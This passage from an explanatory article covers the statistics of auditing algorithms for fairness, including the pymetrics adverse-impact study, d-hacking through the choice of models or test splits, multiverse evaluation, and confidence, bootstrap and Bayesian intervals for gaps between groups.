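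The paper also gives aggregate impact ratios of 0.84 for Black applicants and 0.96 for white applicants. These appear to be averages of the ratios in the separate positions rather than pooled ratios, since a pooled ratio would have to be 1 for the group with the highest pooled rate.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article by the same researchers, illustrates pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. The published figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. If Black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded, a shortfall of 29 percentage points. Those positions received only 26% of Black applicants' applications,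 so the shortfall across all their applications is about 7 points. Large disparities in the opposite direction were rare, with only four positions showing adverse impact against white applicants after the correction. Some cancellation must still have occurred, because the pooled gap between Black and white applicants was smaller, at 5.8 points.

The 26% figure also depends partly on where the test could detect a disparity. The 82 positions received an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other positions analysed received at most about 170. A significance test detects a given gap more easily when a position has more applicants. Some positions with fewer applicants may therefore have had equally large gaps that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

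### The vendor's earlier audits

pymetrics had already passed an outside audit. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined its source code and the records of seven client projects in the summer of 2020. The company paid for the work through a university grant, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, although the paper says that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors confirmed that the code checked models against the four-fifths rule. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by corrupting its training data, and failed.

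The company ran these checks on a set of past players that it called the bias group, which typically had more than 10,000 members and equal shares from each racial group. Equal shares make the estimates for small groups more precise, but the Black players in the set may still differ from the Black people who later apply for a particular job. pymetrics selected the set to match the language and device of the expected applicants, and sometimes their region. Wilson and colleagues warned that the bias assessments might be flawed if the set was not representative. pymetrics told them that it also tested models on real applicants after deployment and replaced any model that failed, but the audit did not cover this process.

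A model could therefore pass the company's test and still show adverse impact on a job's actual applicants, without any error in the code. Bommasani and colleagues do not show how often this happened, because they do not compare the same model's results on the test sample and on the applicants. Their figures for a position may also combine several years of applications. pymetrics used 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so differences between positions reflect both different models and different applicants.

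The company's own researchers had published aggregate results that also showed no disparity large enough to call for scrutiny under US guidelines. The economist Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the new study, attributes its different conclusion mainly to this averaging in an interview by Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*. An average of ratios can hide failures as easily as a pooled rate can. For example, if the impact ratios of many jobs are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.10, about one job in ten falls below 0.8.

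Bana adds that the earlier research covered far fewer positions and that some were overseas, where US employment law may not apply. The new study also has the second weakness. Only 16% of its applicants gave the United States as their country, 54% gave no country, and the most common city was London. It shows how the classifiers' recommendations differed by race, but many of the positions may not be covered by the law that the four-fifths rule helps to enforce.

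Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### The cost of splitting the data

The study recommends that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position, whereas New York City's audit guidance appears to pool data across employers. But splitting the data by position leaves fewer people in each comparison. Dividing a sample into k equal parts multiplies the standard error of each gap between groups by the square root of k.

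Suppose a vendor screens 2,000 applicants from each of two groups, spread evenly over 100 jobs, and the true selection rate is 50% for both groups in every job. When the jobs are pooled, the gap between the groups' selection rates has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so an auditor can be confident that any overall gap is small. In a single job, with 20 applicants from each group, the standard error is 15.8 points. An auditor who applied only the four-fifths rule to each job would find adverse impact against one group in about 23 of the 100 jobs and against the other group in about 23 more, even though the true selection rates are equal.

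Requiring statistical significance removes most of these false alarms, but it also hides real disparities. If a job's true selection rates were 50% for one group and 25% for the other, its impact ratio would be 0.5. With 20 applicants from each group, a test at the 5% level would detect the disparity only about 37% of the time. Correcting for testing 100 jobs would lower that chance further.

Some of the pymetrics positions could hardly have failed the test. A position qualified for the analysis with 30 applicants who had reported their race. If 27 of them were white and 3 were Black, and the model recommended 16 of the white applicants and none of the Black ones, the test statistic would be 1.95. This is just below the threshold of 1.96, so the researchers would not have counted the position as showing adverse impact.

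Correcting for multiple tests reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures as their main results, but note that the uncorrected ones may be just as relevant to enforcement, since an agency can choose which employers to investigate. A false alarm does less harm if it leads only to an inquiry. The correction also protects only against finding a difference where none exists. If a position's true ratio is 0.85, the difference is real, but chance could still push the estimated ratio below 0.8.

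Grouping similar jobs is a possible compromise, but it hid most of the disparities in this study. The researchers sorted the positions for which they had an occupation code into broad occupations. Only architecture and engineering had aggregate ratios below the 0.8 threshold, at 0.65 for Black applicants (8 positions) and 0.79 for Asian applicants (10 positions). For computer and mathematical jobs, the aggregate ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact against them even after the correction.

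Splitting applicants by sex as well as race revealed more adverse impact. About 44% of applications from Black women and about 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their own group. But the split also changes the comparison group, which is the group with the highest selection rate in each position. With more groups, that highest rate is more likely to be high by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio to it.

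### Differences between places and over time

The clearest older evidence on geography comes from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which builds prediction tasks from US census surveys. In one task, a model predicts whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year. The national data for 2018 contain about 1.66 million people. For each task, the paper also provides separate datasets for all fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, 255 in total.

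They found that fairness measures varied greatly from state to state, and so did the effect of methods meant to improve fairness. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, its accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen unpredictably. Larger datasets did not necessarily reduce the disparities. A developer therefore can't assume that a model found fair in one state will be fair in another, even if the sample from the first state was large. These were research models that weren't used to make decisions about people, but the 2026 pymetrics results show that fairness also varies in deployed classifiers, in that case between jobs instead of states.

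Ding and colleagues also showed that the definition of the outcome can change the result. They reconstructed the 1994 census data that many fairness studies use, including Lum and colleagues' study of bias in fairness estimates. The outcome in that data is whether a person earned more than $50,000, which was the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A simple model classified 85% of people correctly overall, but 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, mainly because few people in those groups earned more than the threshold. When the researchers varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates changed substantially. Each threshold applied to the same people but changed the share of each group with Y = 1, and the researchers trained a new model each time.

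In the census data, fairness measures were more stable over time than accuracy. This is encouraging for a regulator that relies on last year's test, but the comparison covers only five years of one survey with a consistent method. In a live system, the applicants and the way officials record outcomes can both change within months.

Either kind of change could help explain the reversal in Amsterdam, where the reweighted welfare model treated nationalities almost equally in testing but not in the 2023 pilot. If the city kept the same model and threshold, any change in the share of each group flagged must have come from the applicants, since the same information always produces the same score. The share wrongly flagged also depends on the investigators, who decide which applications deserved investigation. Their standards may have differed between the old cases and the pilot. Chance could also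 have contributed, because the pilot lasted only three months. To separate these explanations, the city could have had the same investigators review a random sample of old and new applications, without telling them which applications were old or which the model had flagged.

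## How choosing among models and tests makes results look fairer

The reversal in Amsterdam may also have arisen because the developer used test results to choose the model. A result used this way tends to make the chosen model look fairer than it is. This happens whenever someone compares several noisy results and keeps the best one, even in good faith.

### The lowest of several estimates

Suppose a developer builds ten hiring models, each with a true gap of 10 percentage points between men and women. The developer tests each model on a separate random sample, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors below the true gap. The model that looks fairest will then show a gap of 10 − 1.54 × 4 = 3.8 points on average, although it is no fairer than the other nine.

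If the rule accepts gaps of up to 5 points, a single model passes about 11% of the time, and at least one of ten models passes 67% of the time (1 − 0.894¹⁰).

| Models tested | Average of the lowest estimated gap | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 11% |
| 5 | 5.3 points | 43% |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 67% |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 89% |

Developers usually test all their models on the same sample, which weakens the effect. If the sample happens to contain unusually strong female applicants, every model's measured gap shrinks together, and this shared error does not affect which model has the smallest gap. If the estimates have a correlation of ρ, the lowest of the ten estimates is on average 10 − 1.54 × 4 × √(1 − ρ) points, or 7.2 points when the correlation is 0.8.

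Choosing does some good if the models truly differ. Suppose their true gaps vary around 10 points with a standard deviation of 3. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the lowest of ten averages 2.3. Only 9/25 of the variance comes from real differences, so the true gap of the chosen model averages 10 − 0.36 × 7.7 = 7.2 points. The developer has found a fairer model, but the improvement looks almost three times as large as it is. A regulator should therefore not discourage developers from comparing models, but it needs a new estimate for the one they choose.

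### Splits of Boston mortgage data

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, named this problem after p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses data in many ways and reports whichever analysis gives a significant result. D-hacking means choosing models or tests for their favourable fairness results, deliberately or by accident, and so getting results that do not hold elsewhere.

Their main example uses 2,754 mortgage records from Boston. They trained four common types of model with software that tries to reduce the gap in selection rates between women and men. The models were logistic regression; a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between two classes. They repeated the training on ten random splits of the data, each time using 80% for training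 and 20% for testing.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained and tested the models on records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then tested them on records from a more rural part of the region. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. Its second column of figures comes from the split where logistic regression did best.

| Model | Average of ten splits | One split | Suffolk County | More rural area |
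|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 | 6.81 | 12.07 |
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 | 8.69 | 30.63 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 | 1.02 | 5.94 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 | 1.12 | 2.68 |

Logistic regression's average gap was about twice that of the other model types, but it looked the fairest on that one split. Its accuracy there was 92.6%, close to its average of 92.3%, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem. A developer who had made only that split could have chosen the least fair type of model in good faith.

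Black and colleagues picked the most misleading of the ten splits, so their result shows what can happen but not how often. They also retrained the model on every split, so the spread of the ten results reflects variation in both the test sample and training. A rough calculation suggests that variation in training contributed to the spread. Each test sample contained about 550 people. If the selection rates were 90% and 70%, and the less favoured group made up a fifth of the sample, the standard error of the gap between the rates would be 4.6 percentage points. Chance in the test sample would then put the lowest of ten results about 7 points below the average, but it was actually 13 points below.

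Whether an auditor should retrain the model depends on what the regulator is approving. For a finished classifier, the auditor should keep the model fixed and vary only the test sample, as Kamp and colleagues did with the COMPAS data. If the firm will keep retraining the system, variation from the test sample and from retraining both matter. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a bootstrap for this case. It resamples the data, then resamples the training part again and fits a new model each time.

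In the second experiment the models stayed the same, so retraining cannot explain why the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69 to 30.63 points. The model's accuracy also rose, from 82% to 92%. The gaps of all four types also grew when the researchers trained models to predict income in California and tested them in Tennessee. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The accuracy figures for Suffolk County all match whole numbers of correct decisions out of 127, which suggests that the test sample was very small. With 127 people, a gap has a standard error of about 6 points or more, which is enough to account for the change in the support vector machine's gap but hardly for the 22-point rise in logistic regression's.

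The researchers found a similar pattern in 1,000 German credit records, where logistic regression had an average gap of 9.2 points but a gap of only 0.8 on one split. This example is weaker because the four model types' average gaps ranged only from 8.1 to 9.2 points. With 200 people in each test sample, these differences are too small to tell which type is the least fair.

### One model under 28 evaluations

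A developer can also get different results from a single model by testing it differently. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured this with a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. The analyst lists the plausible choices in a study, runs every combination of them and reports all the results.

The models used US census data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as the type of model, the treatment of age and income, and the threshold for a positive decision, gave 61,440 combinations. The fairness measure was the equalized odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. A score of 0 means the groups have equal rates, and 1 means a gap of 100 percentage points.

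The researchers then evaluated every model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They varied three things:

- whether to compare white people with everyone else or to compare each racial group separately
- whether to leave out of the test any groups that the developer had dropped from the training data
- whether to test on the full sample or on one of six parts of it, such as a single city or only US citizens

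This produced 1,720,320 fairness scores. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9, and for 5.80%, the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. One model, which the researchers chose because its scores varied by a typical amount, scored 0.64 when they used the full sample and compared every group. Its scores across all 28 evaluations ranged from 0.02 to 1.00.

These spreads are so large partly because some groups were tiny. The smallest of the nine racial groups made up 0.01% of the data. If only one member of a group in the test sample has public insurance, the group's true positive rate must be either 0% or 100%, and the measure uses the most extreme pair of groups. For the typical model, the scores ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 when each group was counted separately, and from 0.02 to 0.48 when all minorities were counted as one group. Neither range shows how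 the model treats the smallest groups, because the first depends on a handful of people and the second combines the smallest groups with much larger ones.

Some of the 28 evaluations are also less defensible than others. Simson and colleagues included evaluations that exclude minority groups because this occurs in published research, but they call the practice highly questionable. The 94.51% therefore measures how far a score can move if nobody restricts the choices. A regulator would learn more from a shorter list of evaluations that it considers reasonable, with each group's sample size beside every result. Evaluating a finished model in 28 ways takes little computation. Training tens of thousands of models takes much more, but a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important design choices almost as well as the full set.

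### Prompts and settings in tests of generative models

A generative model produces text or images in response to a prompt, so an auditor has to write or collect prompts to serve as the test sample. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) extended the idea of d-hacking to such tests in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*. They had seven language models each write 1,000 questions intended to provoke toxic answers about women, then put the questions to four chatbots. Llama3-8B appeared to be the least fair of the four on all the questions combined, but the fairest on the questions written by one model, Mistral-7B.

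The form of the conversation also mattered. Gemma-2-9B seemed less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B in single-question tests, but it behaved worse when the question came up during a longer conversation. Users can also change a model's fairness after the test by adjusting its sampling settings, which control how random its answers are. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several different tests instead of one.

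Those were small models by current standards, but two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to favour white ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. Finding no bias in one version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the next version will be unbiased.

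The most careful recent test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found much smaller effects. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within each domain, they put different names on the same applications. They tested whether models favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalise them when ranking them side by side, as an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. They chose their main test before collecting any data, and found no such reversal.

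None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, but some would have been significant on their own. Credit applicants with Black names, for example, scored 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.074). An auditor who published only that comparison would have reported a small but significant advantage for Black applicants.

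The layout of the test also affected the ranking. Candidates at the top of a list of four gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect. The estimates were too imprecise to establish that the layout effect was really larger, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the evidence.

An error in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests shows how the mix of cases can produce a false finding. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower in one version. But a flaw in how names were assigned had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for applications with white names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

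### Fresh data and repeated splits

The most direct remedy is to choose a model on one sample and measure its gap on another that was not used to choose it. In the example with ten equally unfair models, the new estimate would average 10 points again instead of 3.8. If the developer has to divide the existing sample in half, the estimate becomes less precise, with a standard error of 5.7 points instead of 4.

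Test data are also fresh only for the first test, because a firm that fails, changes its model and retests on the same people is again choosing by the result. A new sample from the same records as the old one cannot reveal a gap that appears only in another population, such as the more rural area outside Boston.

Black and colleagues recommend that developers use cross-validation for fairness, as many already do for accuracy. Developers would train and test on several splits of the data and report the average result and its uncertainty. For the Boston mortgage data, this would have shown logistic regression's average gap of 20 points. But repeated splits reuse the same people, as the resampled COMPAS test sets did, so ten similar results are weaker evidence than they would be if they came from ten independent samples.

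### A test for whether a fairer algorithm exists

Repeated splits can also help with the legal question of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that serves a legitimate purpose may still be unlawful if such an alternative would serve that purpose equally well. Someone who searches through many algorithms will probably find one that looks both fairer and more accurate on the available data, even if none really is.

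Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a statistical test that allows for the search. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the data must refute, is that no permitted algorithm improves on the current one. In the basic version, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a training sample and a test sample.
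2. Use the training sample to find a candidate algorithm.
3. Check on the test sample whether the candidate is more accurate for each of the two groups and has a smaller gap between them. All three improvements must be significant, so the p-value for the split is the largest of the three.
4. Repeat these steps with new splits and take the median p-value. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, reject the null hypothesis only if the median is below 2.5%.

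The stricter threshold keeps the chance that half or more of the splits give false alarms to at most 5%. If no better algorithm exists, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits give one. If half or more of the splits gave false alarms more than 5% of the time, that average would be higher than 2.5%.

The median also makes it harder for an analyst to cheat by rerunning the test. With one split and a 5% threshold, ten independent reruns would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With seven splits, the median gives a false alarm only if at least four splits do so at the 2.5% level, which would happen less than once in 70,000 runs if the splits were independent. Real splits share data, so the advantage is smaller, but Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median is still harder to manipulate if the number of splits is large enough.

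They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a special care programme. The data covered 48,784 patients. Because the programme was meant for the sickest people, they measured accuracy for each group as the average number of active chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had the following year. They measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' averages.

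The Black patients whom the hospital's algorithm selected were sicker than the white patients it selected. Across seven splits, the Black patients had an average of 6.3 to 6.9 illnesses, and the white patients had 5.0 to 5.3. The candidate algorithms raised both averages to more than 7 and reduced the difference, which had been 1.2 to 1.6 illnesses, to less than 0.5. The median p-value was 0.0001. Further tests supported the conclusion that the hospital could cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy for either group.

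The conclusion depends on how the hospital defines its purpose. When the researchers measured accuracy by patients' expected health costs instead of their illnesses, the test no longer showed that a better algorithm existed. One may still exist. There may have been too little data to detect it, or the method in step 2 may have failed to find it.

### Registered plans, records and confidential test sets

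A firm that picks its own test sample can make its classifier look fair, so other remedies limit or reveal the firm's choices. Black and colleagues suggest that firms register their plan for a fairness test in advance. A useful plan would state the reference population, the groups, the measure, the exclusions and the tolerance. Registration works best when the data do not yet exist, because a firm that already holds its applicants' records can look at the results before writing the plan. A plan can also commit a firm to testing the wrong population.

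Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. Vohra and Ravikiran collected more hiring data after seeing that their first estimate was imprecise, but they disclosed this and kept the additional results separate from the 36 planned comparisons. A regulator could let a firm depart from its plan under the same conditions.

A regulator with records of every model and test could correct for the number of attempts. Suppose a firm must show, with a 5% risk of error, that its gap is below the tolerance. With one attempt and a standard error of 4 points, the estimated gap must be at least 6.6 points below the tolerance. With ten attempts, a simple correction divides the 5% by ten, and the required margin grows to 10.3 points. The correction works only if the records are complete, and an informal look at a result may leave no record. What counts as an attempt can also be unclear when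 a few ordinary design choices produce 61,440 possible models.

A regulator could also run the test itself on a confidential set of cases. Black and colleagues take this idea from earlier work on fair lending and compare it to regulators' stress tests of banks. A firm cannot tailor its model to cases it has never seen, but it can learn about them indirectly if it receives a result after every attempt. Black and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the test set regularly or using several. A confidential set also has to contain all the information that the model uses. That may be feasible for loan applications, but to test a vendor such as pymetrics, the regulator would first need people to play its games. For vendors whose customers use one system in many settings, the researchers propose a simple tool that lets each customer test the system on its own data.

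These proposals were partly a response to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Black and colleagues criticised it for requiring robust tests of safety but not of fairness. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

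## Intervals that express sampling uncertainty

Even on fresh data from the right population, an estimated gap differs from the true gap by chance. An auditor can express this uncertainty by reporting a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose a hiring classifier selects 200 of 400 people in group A (50%) and 19 of 50 people in group B (38%). The estimated gap is 12 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

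### Confidence intervals for the gap and the ratio

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The auditor does not know the true selection rates, so the observed ones take their place in the standard error formula, which gives 7.3 points. The interval is

12 ± 1.96 × 7.3 = −2.3 to 26.3 percentage points

If the auditor drew many random samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Any single interval either contains it or does not, so it would be wrong to say that the true gap has a 95% probability of lying between −2 and 26 points. A second sample of the same size would give an estimate inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, because the second estimate has its own chance error.

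Within the interval, a true gap of 12 points fits the data best, and a gap of 24 points fits as well as no gap. An interval that includes zero is therefore not evidence that a classifier is fair. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance, not for a sample that came from the wrong population or that the developer used to choose the model.

The impact ratio needs an extra step. It cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its estimates spread further upwards than downwards. Taking the logarithm makes them more symmetrical and turns the ratio into a difference:

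log(0.38 / 0.50) = log 0.38 − log 0.50 = −0.274

A small error in a rate p changes its logarithm by about the error divided by p. The variance of the logarithm is therefore p(1 − p)/n divided by p², or (1 − p)/(np). Adding the variances for the two groups and taking the square root gives the standard error:

SE = √( 0.50/(400 × 0.50) + 0.62/(50 × 0.38) ) = √( 0.0025 + 0.0326 ) = 0.187

The interval for the logarithm runs from −0.274 − 1.96 × 0.187 = −0.642 to −0.274 + 1.96 × 0.187 = 0.093. Taking the exponential of these limits gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.10. Values above 1 mean the classifier favours group B.

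With the logarithm, it does not matter which group's rate is the numerator. The interval for A's rate divided by B's is 0.91 to 1.90, and these limits are the reciprocals of 1.10 and 0.53, the limits for B's rate divided by A's. Without the logarithm, the interval for B's rate divided by A's would be 0.48 to 1.04, but calculating the interval for A's rate divided by B's and taking reciprocals would give 0.56 to 1.20.

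### The bootstrap and absolute gaps

Many fairness measures have no simple formula for the standard error. The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling:

1. Draw 400 people at random from the 400 tested in group A, putting each person back after the draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Draw 50 people from group B in the same way.
2. Compute the gap in this new sample.
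3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 gaps. The 250th and the 9,750th are the limits of a 95% percentile interval.

In this example, the result is close to the interval from the formula. A variant, the basic bootstrap interval, swaps the distances from the estimate to the two limits. If the percentile limits are 4 points below the estimate and 9 points above it, the basic limits are 9 points below and 4 above. The reasoning is that if resampling tends to raise the estimate, the original sampling probably did too.

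The bootstrap can fail when an auditor measures the absolute gap, ignoring its direction. Resampled absolute gaps are never negative and rarely exactly zero, so the lower limit of the percentile interval is almost always above zero. If the true gap is zero, the interval therefore almost never contains it. A larger sample does not help, because the interval shrinks as fast as the error in the estimate. The same problem arises with the largest gap among several groups when their true rates are equal.

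*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warns that overestimated disparities may lead developers to make unnecessary adjustments that worsen a model for everyone.

For two groups, a simple solution is to compute the interval for the signed gap and then take the absolute value of every gap in it. The interval from −2.3 to 26.3 points becomes 0 to 26.3. Whenever the first interval contains the true gap, the second contains its absolute value, so the second is right at least as often.

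### Comparisons before and after a model update

Firms often retrain a classifier on newer data, and a regulator may want to know whether the update narrowed the gap. The auditor can run the old and new models on the same people, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the two models agree on 460 of the 500 people in a group. Of the other 40, the new model alone selects 25 and the old model alone selects 15. The group's selection rate has risen by 10/500, or 2 points, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Testing each model on a different 500 people would have given a standard error of 3.2 points if the rates were near 50%.

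Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated such audits over ten reporting periods. They measured the change in the absolute gap, averaged over the periods, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true change.

In one case, the old model's rate was 50% in both groups and the new model's rates were 50% and 55%, so the true gap grew by 5 points. With 2,000 people in one group and 500 in the other, ignoring the sign of the difference raised the old model's estimated gap by 2 points on average but barely affected the new model's, so the estimated increase averaged only about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods reduced the variability of the estimates but not this bias, and percentile intervals contained the true change in only 12% of 2,000 audits. Even so, 58% of the audits correctly concluded that the gap had grown, because an interval can lie entirely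 above zero without containing the true change.

In another experiment, Ceross and Zhu compared percentile and basic intervals for true positive rates in 2,000 simulated audits. An audit reached a conclusion if its interval lay entirely below −0.5 points, between −0.5 and 0.5 points, or above 0.5 points.

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
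| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| No conclusion | 1,919 | 1,581 |

Both kinds of interval had the same width and used the same data and resamples. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions from the basic intervals were that the update had reduced the gap when it had not. A firm that preferred the method that produced more conclusions would also be falsely reassured more often.

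Basic intervals sometimes contain the true change more often than percentile intervals do. In the earlier case where percentile intervals contained it 12% of the time, basic intervals did so 69% of the time. Across 64 simulated settings, however, basic intervals contained it less often than percentile intervals in 41, more often in 19 and equally often in 4. A more cautious method combined exact intervals for every rate. Its intervals contained the true change in all 2,000 audits of that earlier case, but the results were inconclusive in every audit.

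The gap between groups can also narrow while outcomes get worse. In an example with US census data, updating a model reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points, but the false positive rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When Ceross and Zhu weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the update increased the gap by 0.5 points instead.

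### Bayesian credible intervals

A credible interval is a range that probably contains the true gap, given the data. People often want to interpret a confidence interval this way. Before seeing the data, the auditor chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible true rates. The auditor then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution.

A uniform prior treats every selection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If 19 of 50 people are selected, the posterior for that group's rate is a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 32, one more than the 19 selected and the 31 rejected. For the group of 400, both parameters are 201. The auditor can draw thousands of pairs of rates from these two distributions and compute the gap for each pair. The middle 95% of the gaps run from about −3 to 25 points.

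Given the prior and the data, the true gap has a 95% probability of lying in this range. The same draws give a probability of about 59% that the true impact ratio is below 0.8. A confidence interval gives no such probability. However, the Bayesian result depends on the prior, and 95% credible intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. With large groups, the two kinds of interval are nearly the same.

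They can differ greatly in small groups. Ferrara and colleagues compared them on the 1994 census data, counting a prediction of high income as the favourable decision. The table shows 95% intervals, in percentage points, for each group's selection rate minus everyone else's.

| Group | People tested | Standard formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
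| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The model selected neither of the two girls, so their observed selection rate is zero. This makes p(1 − p) zero, and the formula treats the girls' rate as if it were known exactly. The bootstrap has the same fault, because resampling two rejected girls always produces two rejected girls.

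The Bayesian interval is much wider, as it should be for a group of two, but the prior largely determines it. After two rejections, a uniform prior gives the girls an average selection rate of 25%, higher than the rate of about 20% for everyone else. The interval excludes the observed gap of −19.8 points. When Ferrara and colleagues used priors based on the training data, the intervals for this group had lower ends of about −24 or −20 points and upper ends between 0 and 4.

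Ferrara and colleagues combine the methods in what they call size-adaptive testing. Their procedure counts the people selected and rejected, both inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the standard formula. Otherwise it uses the Bayesian interval, and it reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

They tested the choice of 30 as the minimum count on 20 random splits of the census data. Using the formula even for tiny counts produced 1,159 violations across all groups and splits, compared with about 1,097 for any minimum count of 20 or more. The new test found no violations in any split for the small COMPAS subgroup that had failed a fixed tolerance in about half of the splits. That result is more consistent, but it is weak evidence of fairness because the subgroup has so few people.

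### Distributions over confusion matrices

The Bayesian method extends to any measure that depends on correct and incorrect decisions. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, begin with each group's confusion matrix, which counts four kinds of case: qualified people selected, qualified people rejected, unqualified people selected and unqualified people rejected. Their procedure is as follows:

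1. Start with a uniform prior over the probabilities of the four kinds of case, separately for each group.
2. Add the observed counts. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and each of its parameters is one more than the corresponding count.
3. Draw a set of four probabilities for each group from its posterior.
4. Use these probabilities to simulate a new confusion matrix of the same size.
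5. Compute accuracy, the gap in true positive rates and any other measure from the simulated matrices, and repeat from step 3.

If a classifier selects 18 of a group's 20 qualified people, for example, the posterior for its true positive rate has a 95% credible interval of about 70% to 97%. Step 4 adds the chance variation of a new test, which widens the spread of the final results by a factor of about 1.4 in large samples. The results therefore describe what another test of the same size might find. An auditor estimating the true gap should skip that step.

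Each simulated matrix gives all the measures at once, so the method can estimate how likely one model is to outperform another on accuracy and fairness together. Barrainkua and colleagues count a model as better if it is ahead by more than 1 percentage point on at least one measure and not behind by more than 1 percentage point on the other.

They applied this to published results on the 1994 census data, with a test sample of 16,281 people. A standard support vector machine had an accuracy of 84% and a gap in true positive rates of 7 points. A version trained to reduce the gap had an accuracy of 83% and a gap of 9 points. The standard model looked better on both measures, but the probability that it was better was only 54%.

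In a second pair of models, the standard version was more accurate (80.5% against 80.1%) but had a larger gap (5 points against 1). The point estimates suggested no overall winner, while the new method gave a 77% probability that the fairer model was better. Much of this change comes from the method's 1-point margin rather than its treatment of uncertainty. The accuracies differ by 0.4 points, so applying the same margin to the point estimates would also favour the fairer model.

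In cross-validation, the tested models share most of their training data, so their results are correlated. Barrainkua and colleagues reduce the counts to account for this. With ten splits and a correlation of 0.1 between the splits' results, they divide the total counts by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 1,000 tested records count as about 526.

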